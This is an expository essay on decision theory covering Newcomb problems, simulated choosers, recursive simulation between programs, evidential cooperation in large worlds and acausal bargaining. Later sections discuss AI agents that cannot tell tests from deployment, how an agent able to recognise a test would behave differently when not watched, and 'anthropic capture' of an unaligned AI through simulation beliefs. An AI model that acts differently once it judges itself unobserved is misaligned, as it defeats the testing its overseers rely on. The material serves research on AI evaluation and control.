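Earlier work had shown that if all the other choosers are exact copies of the agent, CDT combined with SIA always permits the agent, at the moment of choice, to follow the best plan, meaning the policy that gives the highest average payoff to those who follow it. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same holds for predictors and twins whose behaviour depends on the agent's in more complicated ways.

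In their main example, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank and face a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 points each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and faces the choice twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she herself cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

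1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora's behaviour thus follows Dorothea's, but not perfectly. If Dorothea always defects or always cooperates, Theodora still does the opposite one time in six.

Theodora behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time she woke, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if seven choosers had her evidence, herself and six simulations. Under SIA, her credence is 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is one of Theodora's simulations.

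If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2 points. If she is a simulation, cooperating may tip the majority, which may make Theodora cooperate and earn the real Dorothea 3 points. When every version of Dorothea cooperates about 88% of the time, this chance is worth a third of a point. The two considerations then balance, since

6/7 × 1/3 − 1/7 × 2 = 0

Cooperating 88% of the time is also the best plan. It earns Dorothea about 2.19 points on average, against 2.08 if she always cooperates or always defects. But CDT also permits her to always defect, or to cooperate 36% of the time, which is the worst plan of all and earns about 1.68 points. The simulation beliefs make the best plan defensible, but she needs some other reason to choose it.

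Dorothea also can't use the credences of 1/7 and 6/7 to find out how many copies of her exist, or where, because those credences depend on how many simulations she supposes Theodora runs. She could just as well suppose that Theodora runs four each time and ignores one of them. Her credence that she is herself would then fall to 1/9, and CDT would permit exactly the same policies.

### Where the method works and where it fails

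Simulations can reproduce another party's behaviour exactly if the probability of each of its acts is a polynomial with no negative coefficients in the agent's own probabilities. The majority rule is an example, because the chance that at least two of three simulations take one box is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A square root is not a polynomial, but Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any continuous dependence arbitrarily closely. If the dependence is also smooth, with a definite slope everywhere, they can replace the simulations by weighting each party by how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The best plan is again among those that CDT permits.

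The method fails when a tiny change in policy can suddenly change the payoff. Suppose a predictor pays Ann $1 million if her probability of saying "left" is exactly one half, and nothing otherwise. She also gets an extra dollar if she does say "left". Her best plan is to toss a fair coin. But when she has to speak, CDT permits her to follow the coin only if she is indifferent between the two words. The real Ann prefers "left" by a dollar. To be indifferent, she would have to think that she might be inside the predictor, and that saying "right" there would make the million slightly more likely. If the extra dollar were for saying "right" instead, she would need the opposite belief, although nothing about where she might be has changed.

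Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with sudden jumps, no reasonable theory of self-location makes the best plan permissible. By "reasonable", they mean that the theory gives some credence to being any exact copy that has a chance of existing, and none to positions that have no chance of occurring. The predictor sees one choice per simulation, and no finite number of choices can distinguish a probability of exactly one half from one very slightly higher.

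### Predicting without simulating

A predictor could group people by education, home town or reading habits and look up how each group usually chooses, without simulating anyone. Neal argues in his August 2026 paper that someone with enough money and few ethical scruples could set up such a Newcomb problem today, because the predictor only has to be right slightly more than half the time for EDT and CDT to disagree. This predictor doesn't simulate Ann, so her choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, and Neal recommends taking both boxes.

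He supports this with an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor finds out what most people in Toronto would do, then fills everyone's opaque box if most would take only that box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Ann knows that 80% of Torontonians would make the same choice, but not which one. If she initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely and regards herself as typical, taking one box makes her 80% confident that the boxes are full, and taking both makes her 80% confident that they are empty. A follower of EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But everyone in the city finds the same thing in the opaque box, so people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than their neighbours who take one.

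This version answers a common taunt against two-boxers: if they are so clever, why aren't they rich? In the standard problem, most of them leave with only $1,000, while most one-boxers leave with a million. In Toronto, the two-boxers are always the richer group. A follower of EDT could reply that she cares about how much she can expect to get, not about being richer than her neighbours. The example is therefore unlikely to convert her, but it clearly shows that her choice does nothing to fill the box.

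Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction is different because it would require a detailed simulation of Ann's thoughts and surroundings. Her choice may depend on whether an old memory comes back to her or her pencil breaks during a calculation, and the predictor would have to foresee such things to be right 99.99% of the time. He assumes that the simulation would be conscious, in which case Ann can't tell whether she is in it, and he recommends taking one box. If it wouldn't be conscious, she can tell from her own experience that she is real, and he would treat the case like prediction by categories.

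No one can simulate a person this well today, and it may never be possible. Quantum mechanics forbids perfectly copying an unknown physical state without disturbing it. A coarser copy of a brain might be enough, but Neal suspects that for some people it would often choose differently from the original. A program on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to predict, because the predictor can copy it exactly and run the copy first in the same artificial surroundings. Neal sets this case aside as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would contain two conscious beings or one.

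Cooper and colleagues suggest that Ann might identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate her. If something is certain to match her choice, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself. This would extend the argument to any accurate predictor, but without the causal influence that made it attractive to a follower of CDT. A simulated Ann influences the box because the predictor would fill it differently if she chose differently. If the forecast were instead based on Ann's DNA at birth, no choice of hers would alter it, not even a promise made years before the game.

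Ann may not know which method the predictor uses. Let s be her probability that it simulated her once. Under SIA, her credence that she is the simulation is s/(1 + s), which exceeds the break-even value of 1/1,001 when s is above one in 1,000. Under SSA, it is s/2, so s must exceed about one in 500. With these stakes, a follower of CDT should take both boxes only if she is almost certain that she was not simulated. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, she would take both under SIA unless she thought a simulation at least 10% likely.

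### Whether a simulated chooser would care

The simulated Ann will never spend the money, and the predictor will probably switch her off once she has chosen. If Ann cares only about what happens to her, then if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her. She should therefore choose as though she were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated chooser has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and never knows that she is simulated. He doubts that it is even coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who didn't care about a person so like herself would seem to have no reason to care about her own future. This last step is open to dispute, since most people think their future selves will be them, not just people who resemble them. Armstrong's physically selfish person, who cares only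 about her own body, is unusual but doesn't seem confused.

However, the argument works even if a simulated Ann would care very little about the real one. Suppose Ann is equally likely to be real or simulated, and that if she is simulated, she values each dollar the real Ann receives as much as k dollars of her own. Taking one box is then better whenever k is above 0.001, which means she values the real Ann's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent.

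Neal also raises the worry that there may be no real chooser and no money at all, since someone able to simulate Ann might do so for other reasons. He thinks this worry would be important in practice, but it doesn't reverse the recommendation to take one box. Suppose that for every real Ann there is one simulation that determines what goes into her box and nine others that have no effect on anything. Ann then has credence 1/11 that she is real and 1/11 that she is the simulation that matters. Taking one box is still better, though its advantage falls to about $91,000.

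### Programs that simulate each other

Two agents can also simulate each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but then two programs that implement the same idea in slightly different code would defect against each other.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a more flexible program that simulates what the other program would do against it and then does the same. If both players submit it, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. To prevent this, each program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε instead of running a simulation. The chain of simulations then eventually ends in cooperation, which every program further up copies. With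 the payoffs above, a player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 points with probability ε and 2 otherwise, which on average is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if ε is below one third.

The players who submit these programs make the decisions, and the programs can run without any reasoning about whether they are being simulated. Kovarik and colleagues are more interested in agents that know they may be simulated and take this into account. They imagine a device that simulates both players together and shows them the result before they choose.

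A single simulation doesn't help. If Ann and Ben watch a simulated game on a screen, they know they are real, because the simulated players had no screen to watch. Nothing either of them does now can change the other's choice, so both defect whatever they saw. The simulated players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

### Simulations within simulations

The device becomes useful if the simulated players have one too. The game then goes as follows:

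1. The device tries to simulate the players' whole situation, including the device itself. It succeeds with probability p and refuses with probability 1 − p.
2. If it refuses, the players must choose at once.
3. If it succeeds, the simulated players go through the same steps. The players outside watch the simulation, along with any simulations inside it, and then choose.
4. Only the choices of the real players, on the outermost level, earn points.

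If the device refuses 1% of the time, there are 99 nested simulations on average. The innermost players choose first, then the players who were watching them, and so on up to the real players. Kovarik and colleagues assume that every simulated player cares only about how many points the real player gets. An AI system's designer might well want it to have such goals. Kovarik and colleagues contrast their setup with a scenario of Elga's in which simulators threaten to torture the simulated person, a threat that wouldn't move an agent who cared only about the real world.

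They prove that this game is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with probability p of another round after each one. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The chance that exactly k pairs of players choose, counting the real pair, is

p^(k−1) × (1 − p)

In the repeated game, round k happens with probability p^(k−1). The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − p), and dividing the total score by that gives round k the same weight, p^(k−1) × (1 − p). Any pair of strategies therefore earns the same expected points in both games, even though only one pair's choices count in the simulation game.

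### The view from inside

Suppose Ann has just watched a stack of m simulations and has to choose. She doesn't know how many levels of simulation are above her. The probability that there are exactly n is pⁿ(1 − p), whatever m is. She is therefore real with probability 1 − p and simulated with probability p, just as a player in the repeated game assigns probability p to another round.

Ann can reach this answer without settling the dispute between SSA and SIA. In any stack, only one version of her will have seen exactly m simulations, so no other version has the same evidence. Only a form of SSA with a broader reference class gives a different answer. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a game will last one round or two. Under that rule, a player in the first round should assign a probability of only one third to a second round. Kovarik and colleagues consider this unnatural, because it is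 wrong even for ordinary repeated games.

Now suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen somebody defect in a simulation, in which case they defect. Ann has seen only cooperation. If she cooperates too, the real Ann gets 3 points. If she defects, she gets 5 points if she is real. If she is simulated, the players above her will see her defect and defect themselves, so the real Ann gets 2. Cooperating is at least as good when

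3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + 2p

which means that p must be at least 2/3. This is also the continuation probability that cooperation requires in the repeated game. In the simulation game, it means the device must agree to run a further simulation at least two times out of three. If it does so 99% of the time, defecting earns only 2.03 points on average.

Ann's reason to cooperate is causal. Ben may be watching her from the level above, and what he sees her do can change what he does there. A follower of CDT can therefore cooperate here, although she would defect against a twin whose choice merely resembled hers. Each simulated pair can influence only the pairs above it. The real players are at the top and influence nobody's choice, but they don't know that they are real.

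The equivalence also carries over the drawbacks of repeated games. Always defecting is still stable if both players expect it. Ann could also threaten to defect unless Ben accepts an unfair deal, in which he always cooperates but she defects whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by ten. If p is 0.99, she gets about 3.2 points on average and he gets about 2.7, which is still more than the 2 points he would get from mutual defection. Kovarik and colleagues expect that players would agree to use the device only if both gained by it.

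Cooperation also fails if everyone knows the maximum number of simulations. Players who have watched that many simulations know that they are real, so they defect. The players one level down can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the innermost simulation.

### Telling a simulation from reality

All of these arguments assume that the agent doesn't know whether it is simulated. In Newcomb's problem, someone who could always tell would take one box in the simulation, which would lead the predictor to fill the real box, and then take both boxes in reality and leave with $1,001,000. In the recursive game, players who knew they were real would defect regardless of what they had seen, so simulated players would have no reason to cooperate and the device would be useless.

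An agent that would usually notice if it were simulated may still need to act as though it could be a simulation. Suppose a simulated Ann notices some flaw in her surroundings with probability d, and the real Ann never does. In Newcomb's problem with one simulation, an Ann who has noticed nothing should still take one box unless d is above 99.9%. In the recursive game with p at 0.99, she should still cooperate unless d is above about 98%. These thresholds depend on the stakes and the number of simulations. If p were exactly 2/3, a player who noticed no flaw should defect for any d above zero.

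Kovarik and colleagues think that even if a person's conscious experience could show her that she isn't simulated, the same argument would fail for AI agents. An AI agent runs on a computer whether it is being tested or deployed, and everything it perceives arrives as a stream of bits, which the tester can in principle make identical to what the agent would receive in deployment. They point out that relatively simple AI agents, which act in narrow domains, routinely undergo tests that they can't distinguish from deployment. Most such agents don't reason about whether they are being tested, but a programmer could easily write one that does. Even if more advanced systems could always recognise a test, these simpler agents would still have good reason to be unsure.

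An AI agent's uncertainty also differs from what the simulation hypothesis raises for people. If people learned that they lived in a simulation, they would have to revise their whole picture of the world. An AI agent may already know that its developers run copies of it in tests, how they do so and what they want to find out. It can have a fairly complete picture of the world and be unsure only of which copy it is.

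In practice, whether an agent can tell that it is being simulated depends largely on how much contact it has with the world. Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob will each give generously to a charity if the other does. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each sends her a program that reads a list of earlier results and returns an amount, and she runs both programs in a recursive simulation. Unless Cecile's computer has security flaws, neither program can tell whether its answer will move real money, because its only input is the list. If the programs instead had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing copies of the banks' systems to simulate them, including everything the programs could look up there.

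They therefore suggest asking, for each task, whether any agent is capable enough to do it but simple enough to be simulated without noticing. Alice also needs a way to prove to Bob that her program can't recognise the real game. If he suspects that it can, its cooperation in the simulations gives him little reason to trust it.

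## Agents whose choices are correlated but not causally connected

A twin in another room, or a civilisation beyond the event horizon, may never simulate Ann or see what she does. If Ann follows causal decision theory (CDT), she can leave such agents out of her plans, but if she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she can't always do so, because her choice may be evidence about theirs. An EDT follower who cares about what these agents do has to treat some of them as relevant even though no signal will ever connect them to her.

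### How alike two players must be

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let a be the probability that the twin cooperates given that Ann does, and b the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. With the payoffs used earlier, she expects 3a points from cooperating. From defecting she expects 5b + 2(1 − b), or 2 + 3b. Cooperating is therefore better news when

a − b > 2/3

The twins who matched nine times in ten had a gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is large enough. If the chance of a match is the same whichever move she makes, that chance has to exceed 5/6, or about 83%, for the gap to be large enough.

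The gap has to exceed 2/3 because Ann always loses 2 points by cooperating and always gains 3 if her twin cooperates. Most people are much less alike than this. If a stranger were only two percentage points more likely to cooperate when Ann does, she could expect just 0.06 more points from the stranger when she cooperates, and she would lose 2 points by cooperating.

The writer Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. He argued that two rational people facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best if both give it. Functional decision theory, a more recent rival to CDT, also recommends cooperating with an exact copy. An agent following it considers what would happen if the reasoning that both players share had a different result.

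### Many weak correlations

A gap of 0.02 is far too small to matter between two players, but there may be a great many players. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, combined superrationality with the view that the universe is very large. The proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and it needs four premises:

- There are a great many civilisations that cannot influence one another.
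- Some of their members decide in ways similar enough to Ann's that her choice is evidence about theirs.
- They have different aims from hers, and both they and she care about what happens in places they can't reach.
- The fact that an act would be good news is a reason to do it.

The third premise is needed because nobody beyond the event horizon can send Ann anything. Suppose she wants animals to live well everywhere, and people in a distant galaxy want beautiful buildings everywhere. The first efforts towards an aim usually achieve more than the last, so each side could do a lot for the other's aim while giving up little of its own. If both did so, both aims would be better served.

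Suppose that the thousand civilisations beyond Ann's reach in the hypothesis Many are like this. Cooperating costs her 1 unit by her own values, and each civilisation that cooperates is worth 1 unit to her. If she cooperates, the probability that each of the others does so rises by one percentage point. The advantage of cooperating is then

1,000 × 0.01 × 1 − 1 = 9 units

With a thousand civilisations, cooperating is better news whenever the correlation is above 0.1%. With a correlation of 1%, cooperating is better news only if there are more than 100 civilisations.

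An average of ten extra cooperators can arise in very different ways. If each of the thousand civilisations has an independent 1% chance of deciding as Ann does because it reasons as she does, she can be almost certain that at least one is linked to her. The chance that none is would be about one in 23,000. If instead the civilisations all resemble each other, and there is a 1% chance that they all resemble her, she will most likely give up 1 unit for nothing. EDT treats the two cases alike, but someone who dislikes gambles that will probably fail may not.

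Unlike under CDT, what Ann should do now depends on how many observers she thinks exist. If the correlation were only 0.15%, cooperating would be worth 1.5 units if Many were true. At even odds between Few and Many, she would expect 0.75 units from cooperating and should refuse. If the self-indication assumption (SIA) made her 99.9% sure of Many, she should accept. However, combining EDT with SIA counts extra observers twice, which led Beauty to overpay for her coupons.

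Nobody in this arrangement has to repay anyone in particular. Oesterheld explained, when inviting comments on a draft of his paper, that an agent may help another who could never help it, since this makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help the first agent. Those others don't need to check whether the first agent helped anyone, just as a player facing her copy doesn't need to see the copy's move. They only need to know beforehand that other agents reason similarly.

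Oesterheld concluded that, in practice, people should promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and try to ensure that their descendants, who will be better at working out what distant agents want, cooperate with those agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the later research, but ECL is not currently among its research priorities, according to its *Overview* of the work.

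### When the others' aims and circumstances are unknown

The example assumed that Ann knew what a thousand strangers wanted and could do. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, drops this assumption. He gives each agent a type, which covers both its aims and its circumstances, and an agent knows only its own type. If there are n agents, one of type t expects

(what it achieves for itself) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × (what an agent of type t′ achieves for it)

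where p(t′ | t) is its probability that any other given agent is of type t′. The sum includes agents of its own type. When n is very large, the first term hardly matters, so almost everything Ann cares about happens where she has no influence.

The formula includes a loss that the example left out. Some distant agents share Ann's aims, and they do less for those aims if they compromise too. Suppose she thinks that 60% of the others share her aims and 40% have a single rival aim. If everyone compromises, each agent who shares her aims achieves 1 unit less for them, and each of the rest achieves g units more. She gains only if 0.4g is more than 0.6, so g must be above 1.5. If she were sure that everyone shared her aims, she would gain nothing by compromising.

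This also makes good partners hard to find. They have to decide in a similar way to Ann but want different things, and agents who think like her may well share her aims. If her choice is stronger evidence about agents who share her aims than about those who don't, g has to be even larger.

Treutlein examines two types of agent that start with equal resources and can spend them on either type's aim. Suppose that an agent's spending benefits an aim in proportion to the square root of the amount spent, and that each type assigns the same probability to another agent being of the opposite type. The best symmetrical compromise is then as follows.

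| Probability that another agent is of the opposite type | Share of resources each agent gives to the other aim | Gain over everyone pursuing their own aim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Halving the probability from 50% to 25% cuts the gain by almost 90%. Ann is less likely to have partners, and any partners she has give less because they are also less sure of having partners. Armstrong called this the "double decrease". It is less severe if returns diminish faster, for example when the gain grows with the logarithm of what an agent spends. Doubts about whether others accept superrationality have the same effect, because they lower the probability of useful partners.

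The parties also have to settle on the same compromise without speaking to each other. Treutlein shows that unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, they could change their choices in a way that helps some and hurts none. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a natural choice, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. But it is unclear what "without a deal" means when nobody bargains. A subgroup may also do better by leaving and making its own arrangement.

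Knowing that the other agents follow EDT is not enough to predict which compromise they will aim for. Treutlein uses the idea of a dependency equilibrium, a shared set of beliefs under which every act that anyone might perform is the best available, given what it indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. He proves that any outcome that improves on what the parties get when each ignores the correlations between their choices can be one too, and there may be many such outcomes.

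### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who thinks CDT is probably right should generally still act as though EDT were right. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold doses of a cure, and each dose saves a life. The first box always holds one dose. The second holds ten or none, depending on the forecast of a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

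Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both is better by exactly one life. If Ann gives EDT a credence of only 1%, and weighs each theory's stakes by her credence in it, she compares

0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

and takes both boxes. Now suppose that other people face the same problem, and that her taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do so. Each adds 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT and nothing to those under CDT. The stakes under EDT have to reach 99 lives to tip the balance, which takes about 1,025 such people.

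The argument depends on hedging, which here means giving weight to a theory one thinks is probably false. MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with a case in which the first box is certainly empty. A follower of CDT is then indifferent between taking one box and taking both, while a follower of EDT strongly prefers taking one. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT has nothing to lose by taking one box, so it seems she should. This is persuasive, but it only shows that a less credible theory can break a tie. For the wager to work, the less credible theory must also be able to outweigh a real loss under the theory she finds more credible.

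MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that a person who is unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty. Instead of hedging, for example, she could simply follow the theory she finds most credible. Choosing between these two approaches seems to require a third theory, and so on. They leave this problem unsolved and argue only that if people ought to hedge, they should usually side with EDT.

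The wager can also fail if harmful correlations cancel out the helpful ones. Some agents might tend to take both boxes when Ann takes one, and evil twins might choose as she does but use their winnings to do harm. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance between helpful and harmful correlations would be a striking coincidence. If the harmful ones predominated, EDT would still have the higher stakes but would recommend taking both boxes.

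However, an imbalance helps Ann only if she has some idea which way it goes. If she thinks a surplus of a billion agents is equally likely in either direction, the two possibilities cancel out, and she need only consider her own boxes. Simple cluelessness was harmless for the same reason. She has some reason to expect helpful correlations, since she herself is one agent with her aims and way of reasoning, but a single example is weak evidence of how a billion others will behave.

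Many people object to the wager because it lets a tiny credence in EDT determine which act to choose. If Ann gave EDT one chance in a billion, about 11 billion people correlated with her at 1% would be enough to overrule CDT. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. In an infinite universe, any credence above zero may be enough. One way to compare acts there is to add up the expected value within larger and larger regions around Ann. As the regions expand, the stakes grow without limit under EDT but stay the same under CDT. However, moving the same people to different places, without making anyone better or worse off, can change which act this method favours.

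They respond to the worry about tiny credences by arguing that nobody should be that sure of CDT while informed philosophers still disagree. This makes the wager reasonable for someone who is, say, 20% confident in EDT. It does little for someone whose confidence is one in a billion, because the wager then favors EDT only because the universe is so large. She could use the same reasoning to follow any other improbable theory on which her choices mattered to infinitely many people, including one that recommended the opposite.

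### Which correlations are worth investigating

If Ann accepts EDT, she will want to know which agents to help. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden measures correlation by the gap used above, a − b, and points out that this gap need not be the same in both directions. If Ann already has good evidence about what Carol will do, she learns little more about Carol from her own choice, but Carol may still know nothing about Ann and so could learn more about Ann from hers.

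Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Ann's choice is evidence about Ben's, with a gap of 0.5, but not about Carol's. Likewise, Ben's choice is evidence for him about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence for her about Ann's. Ann should send money to Carol, because that is evidence that Ben sends money to Ann, and she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If she sent money to Ben instead, that would be evidence that Ben sends money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Ann. In general, an agent should help those who take their own choices to be evidence about hers.

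The same principle determines which information is worth buying. Suppose each of the three links is either perfect or absent, with equal probability, and anyone can check one link for 10 cents. Ann expects Ben to follow the matching policy if her link to him exists.

| Ann's policy | Expected receipts | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send $3 to Carol without checking | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
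| Check whether her own choice is evidence about Ben's, and send only if it is | $0.75 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| Check whether Carol's choice is evidence about hers, and send only if it is | $1.50 | $0.60 | $0.90 |

In the second row, Ben also sends money only if his own choice is evidence about Carol's, so Ann receives half as much. In the third row, Ben sends Ann money whenever her choice is evidence about his. She loses nothing that her choice could have brought her, and she keeps her dollar half the time.

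Finnveden assumes that no agent predicts or observes what another does, so the results cover only correlation between similar reasoners. When this assumption holds, Ann can apply the results to a stranger by asking whether he would regard his own choice as evidence about hers. To answer that for a distant civilisation, she would have to guess what its members know about people like her.

### How knowing more can remove a correlation

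Learning how many others will cooperate can remove an EDT follower's reason to cooperate, even when the number is high. Suppose Ann thinks it equally likely that 80% or 20% of people who reason as she does will cooperate. She should then expect each of the others to cooperate with probability 68% if she cooperates and 32% if she defects. Now she reads a reliable survey showing that the figure is 80%. Her estimate becomes 80% whatever she does, so her choice no longer gives her evidence about theirs. The survey hasn't changed how anyone else behaves, but a follower of EDT who would have cooperated before reading it may defect afterwards.

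Thinking hard can have the same effect as the survey. If Ann could work out from theory alone what a distant civilisation will do, she would learn nothing more about it from her own choice. Likewise, a more advanced civilisation that already knew how humans behave would learn nothing more about Ann from its own choice. Deliberating also changes which agents Ann resembles. Once she has followed the argument for ECL to the end, her choice is evidence mainly about others who have followed it too, and they may be a small minority.

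One remedy is for Ann to commit before she learns too much. Finnveden considers a follower of EDT who can design the agent that will make her later decisions. The designer would want this successor to help the agents she was correlated with when she designed it, even if the successor's own choices were evidence about nobody. She would also want it to keep looking for evidence about who those agents were. But it should not count the designer's actual choice as evidence, because once that choice is known, nobody else's decision can seem correlated with it.

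### Whether there is a fact to find

Two people who accept evidential decision theory (EDT) may still disagree about a correlation. Suppose one thinks a distant agent will cooperate with probability 0.9 if they themselves cooperate and 0.3 if they don't, while the other thinks the probability is the same either way. Each person will make only one of the two choices, so only one of their two estimates could ever be tested. On one view, there is therefore no plain fact for these estimates to match, and people make them by applying rules of thumb learned from other cases.

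That view suggests that the two could settle their disagreement by testing their rules of thumb on questions with known answers, then using the more accurate rules to judge the distant agent. This could work fairly well for people on Earth, since researchers can watch many pairs of twins play and count how often their choices match. It would work much less well for other civilisations, because nobody has a sample of them, and rules that predict human twins may not predict them. A coin toss would not help here, although it did with causal influence. The 1% in the examples above is an assumption, and nobody knows how to replace it with a measurement.

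Armstrong, whose anthropic decision theory also relies on linked choices, adds that Ann can only hypothesise about partners of this kind. She can reason about how often life arises and what evolution tends to favour, but she has no information about any particular civilisation, and they have none about her. If humans were unusual, they could not let anyone know, so no one would adjust their plans to suit them. Distant agents may also have incompatible aims or different ideas of fairness, and some may have been built to refuse all such deals. He thinks there could be enough possible partners to make up for these obstacles, but warns that guesses about imagined partners are open to bias.

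### Bargaining without contact

ECL relies only on similarity between agents, whereas in acausal trade, as Treutlein uses the term, agents who can't communicate reach an agreement by simulating each other. For example, Ann's civilisation simulates another, sees that it would protect animals if humans built beautiful things, and builds them. The other civilisation simulates humans, sees that they would build beautiful things if it protected animals, and protects them. But to predict what humans will do, the other civilisation has to simulate humans simulating it, and so on without end.

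Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, considers this the wrong picture. His first objection is that simulation is wasteful, because agents can reason about each other without running each other. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and let x be the statement "both programs cooperate". Write □x for "x is provable". Each program searches for a proof that □x implies x, and cooperates if it finds one. A short result called Payor's lemma shows that they will cooperate:

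1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, it is true whatever else holds.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because anyone with a proof of x can use step 1 to prove that □x implies x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, because that is how the programs work.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because steps 1 to 4 are a proof of it.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

The argument ends after six lines and doesn't need the small chance of immediate cooperation that was necessary when programs simulated each other. The lemma also applies to programs that aren't copies of each other, as long as each follows the rule.

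Critch's second objection is to trading with one partner at a time. He thinks a civilisation would do better to ask what distant agents in general value, since many of them might then reward it at once. He also expects these agents to have something more like a society than a market, with shared norms as well as exchanges. He suggests that one likely norm is respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's home, or another civilisation's territory, without consent. Many different beings could arrive at this norm by asking what everyone else would accept. He considers moral philosophy an approximate version of this reasoning, so he expects the reasoning to lead to fairly ordinary kindness rather than strange bargains.

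His argument makes identifying partners easier, because Ann needs to know only what is common among distant agents, but it doesn't remove the problem. The six lines show that agreement is possible between programs that follow a certain rule and can read each other's code, but Ann can't read the code of a civilisation beyond her horizon. It also isn't obvious that distant agents would settle on norms about boundaries. They might instead combine all their aims into one. Many might be machines that other civilisations built by accident, and the aims of such machines would be even harder to guess.

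### The causalist's reply

A follower of CDT can accept every number in these examples and still refuse to cooperate. Changing Ann's choice from outside would not change what the thousand civilisations do, so she only loses 1 unit by cooperating. People who cooperate may tend to live in universes where distant agents do more for their aims, but Ann can't change which universe she is in by giving something up. This argument would fail only if one of those agents had simulated her in detail before acting, since she might then be the simulation, and her choice could affect what that agent does.

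How many such agents exist, what they want and how they reason are questions of fact, though most of the answers can't be observed. The strength of a correlation depends partly on those facts and partly on what Ann already knows, so a survey could reduce it to zero. Whether an act being good news is a reason to do it, and whether to hedge when unsure, are questions about how to decide, and even a complete census of the universe could not settle them. If the census showed that Ann's civilisation was alone, followers of both theories would keep the 1 unit. If it showed a thousand others correlated with her at 1%, followers of one theory would value cooperating at 9 units and followers of the other at −1.

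## When other agents have reason to mislead

An agent looking for other agents has to consider what they want it to believe because, unlike stars, they may choose what it sees. A civilisation can keep quiet, an agent can wait until a test is over before it responds, and a simulator can change the reading on any instrument.

An agent that wants to mislead Ann can also make good evidence worthless. Suppose she receives a message that 90% of friendly civilisations would send but only 10% of hostile ones. If she began with even odds, she should now be 90% confident that the sender is friendly. But hostile civilisations that know how she reasons have reason to send it too. Once 90% of them do, she learns nothing from it, and her confidence returns to 50%. The message stays useful only if sending it would harm a hostile civilisation more than her trust would benefit it.

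Some agents might influence Ann without sending her anything. They only need her to think that she may be in a simulation they control.

### Anthropic capture

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces this idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. Nelson suggested that a friendly AI might manipulate a hostile one by running simulations of it. Bostrom later discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it anthropic capture. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might do what it expects the simulators to reward, even if it is in fact real. The reasoning has four premises:

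- The agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated.
- It thinks that some of the agents in its position are simulated, perhaps because it accepts the simulation argument.
- It has some idea of what the simulators will reward.
- The reward, weighted by the chance of getting it, is worth more to the agent than what it gives up.

The simulators have no causal influence on a real agent that gives in. The agent gives in only because of its own expectations about them. If its beliefs were the same, it would have behaved the same way even if someone had stopped them from running any simulations.

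### What a concession is worth

Suppose that for each real agent in Ann's position there are k simulated ones with the same evidence. Conceding costs her c if she is real and earns her B if she is simulated. If she counts every agent equally, her credence that she is simulated is k/(1 + k), and her expected gain from conceding is

(kB − c) / (1 + k)

so conceding pays when kB is greater than c. Let k be 0.01, B be 1,000 and c be 1. There is then only one simulation for every hundred real agents, and Ann is 99% confident that she is real. But kB is 10, so she should concede, for an expected gain of about 8.9. She should do so as long as k is above 0.001.

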